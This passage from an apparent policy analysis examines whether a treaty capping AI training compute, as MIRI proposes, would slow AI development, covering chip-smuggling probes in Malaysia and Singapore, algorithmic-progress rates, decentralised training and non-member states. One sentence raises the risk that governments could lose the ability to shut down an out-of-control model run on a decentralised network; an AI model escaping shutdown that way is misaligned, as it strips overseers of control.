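Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, apparently kept receiving large shipments of chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments. In December 2025 Nvidia also said its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

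The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix operated chips in Johor for Alibaba, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. A count of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres could show whether any are missing, but not who is using the rest. Before November 2026, it was also unclear whether renting the chips to a Chinese company broke US law.

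Prosecutors have had some success with smaller cases. US authorities have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. Singapore has charged an executive over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the case would involve about 7,300. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, so even a large case may cover only a few percent of the total.

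Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). He also wants to know who operates each site. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are running.

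The disclosure duty will cover only chips under US export controls, and the government expects to present the bill in 2027. In November 2026 the ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst in the article said operators had never had to disclose these customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who uses their tenants' chips. The ministry would have to ask the tenants, who may rent the chips out to others.

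Electricity figures could reveal large mismatches, such as a site that imported thousands of chips but uses hardly any power, though they can't replace a count of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that chips' power use varies and that a lack of physical audits could undermine the law. The minister has not said whether owners must report serial numbers. Without them, inspectors could not tell whether a chip in the building is the one the owner imported.

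These cases suggest that governments can count chips fairly well at the factory but lose track of them after resale or rental. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling into China is more than five times its lowest. A new registry would start with gaps like these, and MIRI's treaty would give governments 120 days to close them. Inspectors with access to every large data centre could do much better than export officials because they could check serial numbers on site. To trace chips already outside those buildings, they would have to start with old sales records and ask each buyer where the chips went.

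## Whether a cap on clusters would slow AI development

The case for a cap rests on four premises:

1. More dangerous models need very large amounts of training compute.
2. A cap keeps most of the world's chips out of such training.
3. Developers who split their training over a network can't gather enough chips to make up for the loss.
4. Governments would find large attempts.

If all four conditions hold, a cap would delay AI development by years. They mostly hold for training runs as large as Grok 4's, provided the rule counts linked sites together. They hold much less well for runs near MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given level of ability.

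### How much compute a dangerous model needs

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only learn that after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. Officials can instead set a limit on FLOP in advance.

MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take. The number can't be calculated from scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to a model's prediction error, because a lower error doesn't translate directly into particular abilities and the formulas assume that training methods and data stay the same.

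MIRI chose its limit of 1e24 FLOP mainly out of caution. It considers current frontier models not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but uncomfortably close. AI companies say they can't rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there are signs that AI is speeding up AI research. MIRI also expects a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and by then a training run of this size will produce a better model than it would today. It describes the limit as a gamble that this much compute, with the methods known when the treaty starts, is not enough to build a superintelligence.

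One commenter on MIRI's proposal thinks that 1e20 FLOP might be enough, which is about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter wants a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing one. The researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that fixed thresholds will probably fail. MIRI's treaty partly addresses this problem by letting its technical body lower the limits, but that only helps as long as inspectors can still find runs that small.

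### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range for this reduction of a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

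The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures how quickly the least compute needed for a given benchmark score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across score levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

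The next table applies these rates to a fixed limit of 1e24 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much compute, so a permitted run could match it after ln(500) ÷ ln(yearly factor) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 1e24 FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman's assumption for a world under MIRI's treaty | 1.5 times | 15 years |
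| Older estimate that MIRI's treaty cites | 3 times | 5.7 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2.7 years |
| MIRI's best guess | 20 times | 2.1 years |
| MIRI's highest estimate | 60 times | 1.5 years |

A model that matches Grok 4 is not necessarily dangerous. If a dangerous model would take a hundred times Grok 4's compute with today's methods, the limit would last another 4.2 years if progress is threefold a year, or another two years if it is tenfold. The rate of progress matters more than the exact limit. At tenfold a year, lowering the limit tenfold gains only one year.

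The higher rates probably overstate how fast AI would progress under a cap, because they measure catching up, which is easier than going further. A developer who wants to match an existing model can use it to produce training data or to teach a smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example of such distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Under a cap, developers could still learn from today's models, but nobody would train larger ones for them to learn from.

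The data are also poor. Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. In the discussion below MIRI's article, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that its results ranged too widely and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. He first attributed the high figure to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew this after a new calculation without them still gave a median of 16. Shah agreed that a rate of 3 is too low for catching up, and his own forecast implied about 13.

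Some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language model. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer in runs of 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3e16. Extrapolating to 1e23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2 times a year. That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the exact number is unreliable. But if the pattern holds, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers couldn't use or test methods that only work at a larger scale.

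MIRI's restrictions on research matter more to its treaty than the choice of 1e24 FLOP as the limit. The limit might hold back models of Grok 4's ability for 15 years with those restrictions, but for only two to six years without them. The 15-year estimate depends on Rahman's figure of 1.5 times a year, which is an assumption about how well governments could restrict research, something nobody has tried.

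### Gains from reinforcement learning and inference

Developers increasingly improve models after pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. A cap on clusters would hinder this kind of training less than pretraining, because reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant machines.

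A limit in FLOP also allows more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours to perform the same number of FLOP. The extra chip-hours raise the developer's costs and make the training easier to notice for inspectors who track chip-hours.

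A trained model can also do better if it spends more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold counts training compute and none imposes duties based on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute and expects inference to grow further. A rule that counts only training FLOP therefore misses a growing part of a system's capability.

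It is unclear how much ability developers can gain through reinforcement learning. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that it gives poor returns. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* summarises his argument: a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on this and that the cost of a given ability falls fast anyway. If Ord is right, a cap works better against reinforcement learning than the cap's critics fear, but owners of large inference clusters could still get more out of existing models.

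MIRI's treaty partly addresses this problem by setting a stricter limit on further training and monitoring large inference clusters. The EU and Californian thresholds include no comparable control on inference.

### How many chips a cap would keep out

Whether the second premise holds depends almost entirely on how the rule defines a cluster. If the rule limits each site but lets owners link sites by fibre, large companies lose about 5% of their training speed and hardly any chips. If it counts linked sites together and inspectors can check what the sites do, as under MIRI's treaty, it keeps most registered chips out of large training runs.

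A rule that covered only the leading AI developers would miss most chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. That would leave more than 8 million H100-equivalents for other work, such as running recommender systems or serving cloud customers, and their owners could have rented some of them out for training.

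A ban on large runs would also not stop most research. According to an Epoch AI article, final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Many experiments fit in small clusters, and developers could use the chips freed by the ban to run more of them. That could speed up the search for methods that need less compute, unless governments restricted that search too.

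### Whether scattered developers could catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. But the compute used in these runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs had grown 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in five to five and a half years.

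The compute used in the largest training runs on scattered computers seems to be growing more slowly than before. Covenant-72B, the largest such run with published results, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024 and less than twice as much as Consilience did in 2025. These are too few runs to establish a trend, but they don't support a growth rate of 20 times a year.

To estimate how far training over the internet could grow, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP/s. Bitcoin miners, who are paid for their computing, own equipment worth about $30 billion. Their machines can't train AI models, but the same money would buy a gigawatt of AI data centres.

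| Network | Possible training run | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (actual run) | 4.8e23 FLOP | a thousandth | half |
| Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2e25 FLOP | a twenty-fifth | 20 times |
| AI network with Bitcoin's investment | 3e27 FLOP | 6 times | 3,000 times |

These figures are generous. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan warn that folding@home's speed doesn't carry over directly to AI training, because the work is very different. At its peak, folding@home used about 280,000 graphics cards. If each card were a node, Epoch AI's rule for lost efficiency implies that a training run would need about 11 times as much compute as in one cluster, so it would be equivalent to only about 2e24 FLOP in one cluster. The rule is little more than a guess at this size.

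Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible but that developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. The arithmetic supports this. If internet training runs grew 20-fold a year, they would take almost three years to get from 6e23 FLOP to 3e27 FLOP, the size that investment on Bitcoin's scale would allow. By then the frontier, growing fivefold a year, would have reached about 5e28 FLOP, some 16 times as much. The gap would be smaller if frontier growth slowed before then. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers may keep up fivefold growth for only another one or two years.

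However, Epoch AI compares internet training with frontier training runs that keep growing. Under a treaty with MIRI's limit, legal runs would stop at 1e24 FLOP, so a developer using scattered computers would only have to exceed that to train the largest new model. Covenant-72B already used about half that much compute. The third premise is therefore very likely true if the aim is to stop models far beyond Grok 4, but false if the aim is to enforce MIRI's limit.

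Who is doing the training also matters.

Volunteers and small start-ups have the fewest chips. They also recruit in public, so a government would know about their projects and could prosecute the organisers. A ban would probably reduce their networks to people willing to join in secret.

Large companies can afford the chips and the extra compute that training on scattered computers requires. They also have the most to lose by breaking the law, since they have known premises, thousands of employees and assets that a court can seize. Frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet today because they can build more efficient data centres. If a law banned those data centres, many companies would presumably obey it and spend their money on permitted uses of AI.

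Governments can buy or seize chips, protect a training project from their own courts and treat the extra cost as a defence expense. Needing two or three times as many chips would hardly deter a state that believed its security was at stake. The third premise is therefore weakest for governments. It also matters most for them, because the purpose of a treaty between the United States and China is to stop each government from running such a project.

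### How long a slow run is worth continuing

A developer short of chips could train for longer. But if a run takes too long, a later run with better chips and methods may overtake it.

In 2022, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the limit lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later means buying better chips but having less time to use them. The total compute is the speed that the budget buys on the starting date times the time left. If that speed grows at a continuous yearly rate g and the run lasts L years, waiting one more day raises the speed by a fraction g ÷ 365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1 ÷ (365 × L). The two balance when L = 1 ÷ g. Better software and rising budgets are also reasons to wait, so their rates are added:

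**longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)**

The rates in the formula are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, because growth compounds. Software that becomes three times as efficient in a year has a rate of ln(3), or 1.10. Rahman calculates two cases, one with today's growth and one in which MIRI's treaty slows progress without stopping it.

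| | Growth today | Rate | Growth under a treaty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 1.37 times a year | 0.31 | 6% a year | 0.06 |
| Software | 3 times a year | 1.10 | 50% a year | 0.41 |
| Spending | 3.5 times a year | 1.25 | 3% a year | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 2.67 | | 0.49 |
| Longest useful run | | 4.5 months | | 2 years |

If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the limit today falls to about three months. But if a company can add new chips during a run, it has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. Epoch AI therefore left spending out of a 2025 update and got 8.6 months. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false, but that a limit of about a year should still hold while hardware and methods improve as fast as they have. The model is more reliable for the direction in which the limit moves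 than for its exact length.

Anything that slows the whole field also gives slow runs more time, which is awkward for supporters of a cap. In two years, the same chips do 5.4 times as much arithmetic as in 4.5 months, or 2.8 times as much as in 8.6 months. A run spread over 34 nodes needs roughly 2 to 2.7 times as much compute as one in a single cluster, so the extra time would make up for the whole loss. A run over 625 nodes needs 3.5 to 6.6 times as much, and the extra time could still make up for most of the loss.

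An example is MIRI's own limit for unregistered chips, 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that these would take 730 days to reach 1e24 FLOP. That speed would require 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation or 16-bit numbers at full speed. Today, no sensible developer would start such a run, because others would overtake it long before it finished. Under the treaty, 730 days would be just within the maximum useful length for a training run.

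MIRI replies that a longer run is more likely to be caught. Rahman expects whistleblowers, inspections and financial investigators to push evaders towards shorter runs, which means using less compute or more sites. This is plausible for a company but less so for a government that controls the site and the staff, and two years is not long for a secret state project.

### Whether governments would find large attempts

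For a training run of Grok 4's size, the fourth premise is fairly strong, because few companies own enough chips and large sites are hard to hide. Transformer warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, because reinforcement learning may not need large sites or much optical fibre.

MIRI concedes that a training run of 1e26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 1e24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. It chose the lower limit anyway because it gave more weight to safety than to ease of monitoring. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but may permit a dangerous model. Algorithmic progress worsens this tradeoff every year by reducing the compute needed to train such a model.

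MIRI believes better rules can close the gap. Rahman concludes that registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work can together make scattered training detectable again. Evaders would have to escape all of them, because inspectors need only one lead. The argument is strongest for private developers, and for a treaty that starts before many more untracked chips are in circulation.

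Kryś and colleagues are more worried about training that nobody controls. They distinguish distributed training, which one organisation coordinates across several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computers and no central body controls the run. A government can order the organisation to stop, but a fully decentralised network would have no operator to order, because its computers would check each other's work, admit new members and replace any that dropped out.

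They describe four risks:

- Developers could divide a run between cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, and work on customer checks is progressing too slowly to prevent this.
- Capable models could spread to more people, even if today's publishers of free models stopped releasing them.
- Large training runs could become harder to detect.
- Governments could lose the ability to shut down a model that is out of control or in the wrong hands.

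The last risk is that a network could run the finished model on its members' computers as well as train it there. Anyone can download an open model today, but running many copies still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres where a government can intervene. Governments would lose that option if the network ran the model itself. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no network had become fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for it.

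Kryś and colleagues think compute still matters, because large companies can adopt any method that improves scattered training and will still have more chips to use it with. Export controls therefore remain useful. They also see benefits in decentralised training, such as checking the power of a few companies and learning from private data without moving it off its owners' computers. They think governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier and society can defend itself against them.

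### Countries outside the agreement

Critics of a treaty fear that it would slow the careful countries and let the reckless ones overtake them. MIRI takes this danger seriously and adds others. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and members could run secret projects there. Companies in those countries could undercut their competitors, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement or leave it.

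MIRI's main reply is that non-members would have few chips, because members would control the supply of new ones and the old ones would wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined would get access to the members' clusters for approved uses and help with the cost of monitoring. Those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, and a country that came close to superintelligence could face cyberattacks and have its hardware seized or disabled. Members could also arrest their own citizens for helping a banned project abroad. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

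This reply is strong if both the United States and China join. In a chart based on Epoch AI's data, the writer Dror Poleg attributes nearly all estimated compute for frontier training to these two countries. If either stays out, the reply fails, because that country would have a large stock of chips and, in China's case, a growing chipmaking industry.

Even if both countries joined the treaty, better algorithms could help a small country outside it catch up. MIRI thinks it would take a country with little compute many years to cancel out the members' advantage this way. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 1,000 H100s complete about 1.6e25 FLOP in a year, a thirtieth of what was used to train Grok 4. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, a country with that many chips would need about three years of progress to close the gap. At MIRI's best guess of 20 times a year, it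 would need little more than one year. Those rates come from a world in which thousands of researchers share ideas and have plenty of chips, so an isolated country should progress more slowly. But MIRI's estimate of "many years" can only be relied on if the treaty stops most research elsewhere.

### A sudden jump when the cap is lifted

A cap may also lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends. Developers would keep finding better training methods while it was in force, and data centres might keep adding chips for inference. Once the cap was lifted, a company could combine all these methods and chips in one training run. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study models of intermediate capability.

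Suppose a cap of 1e24 FLOP lasts five years while software improves by 50% a year, becoming 7.6 times as efficient. If a company then trains a model with 5e26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4 used, its effective compute is 3,800 times that of the largest run allowed before. Without a cap, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, with compute growing fivefold and software efficiency threefold. The company would therefore make about three years of normal progress in one step.

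A jump of this kind would make up only part of the delay. The new model would have only 7.6 times the effective compute of Grok 4, which an uncapped field would have reached in about nine months, so the five-year cap would have delayed the field by more than four years. If the industry had meanwhile built enough data centres for Epoch AI's design of 5e28 FLOP, the first run after the cap could be a hundred times larger. That would make the jump far bigger and shrink the delay to about two and a half years. These estimates assume that an uncapped field would keep up its present pace for five years. If it would have slowed anyway, the delay from the cap would be shorter.

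The jump could be worse if some methods help only in large runs. Methods that seemed useless under the cap might turn out to work well in developers' first runs above it. Missing these gains would also have slowed progress while the cap was in force.

Governments could soften the jump by raising the limit in small steps and testing the models at each one, as MIRI's treaty would allow. They could also limit how many chips the industry adds during the pause. If the treaty collapsed, governments would have no time for either, and a country that expected a collapse would have good reason to stockpile chips and hold back its best methods until then.
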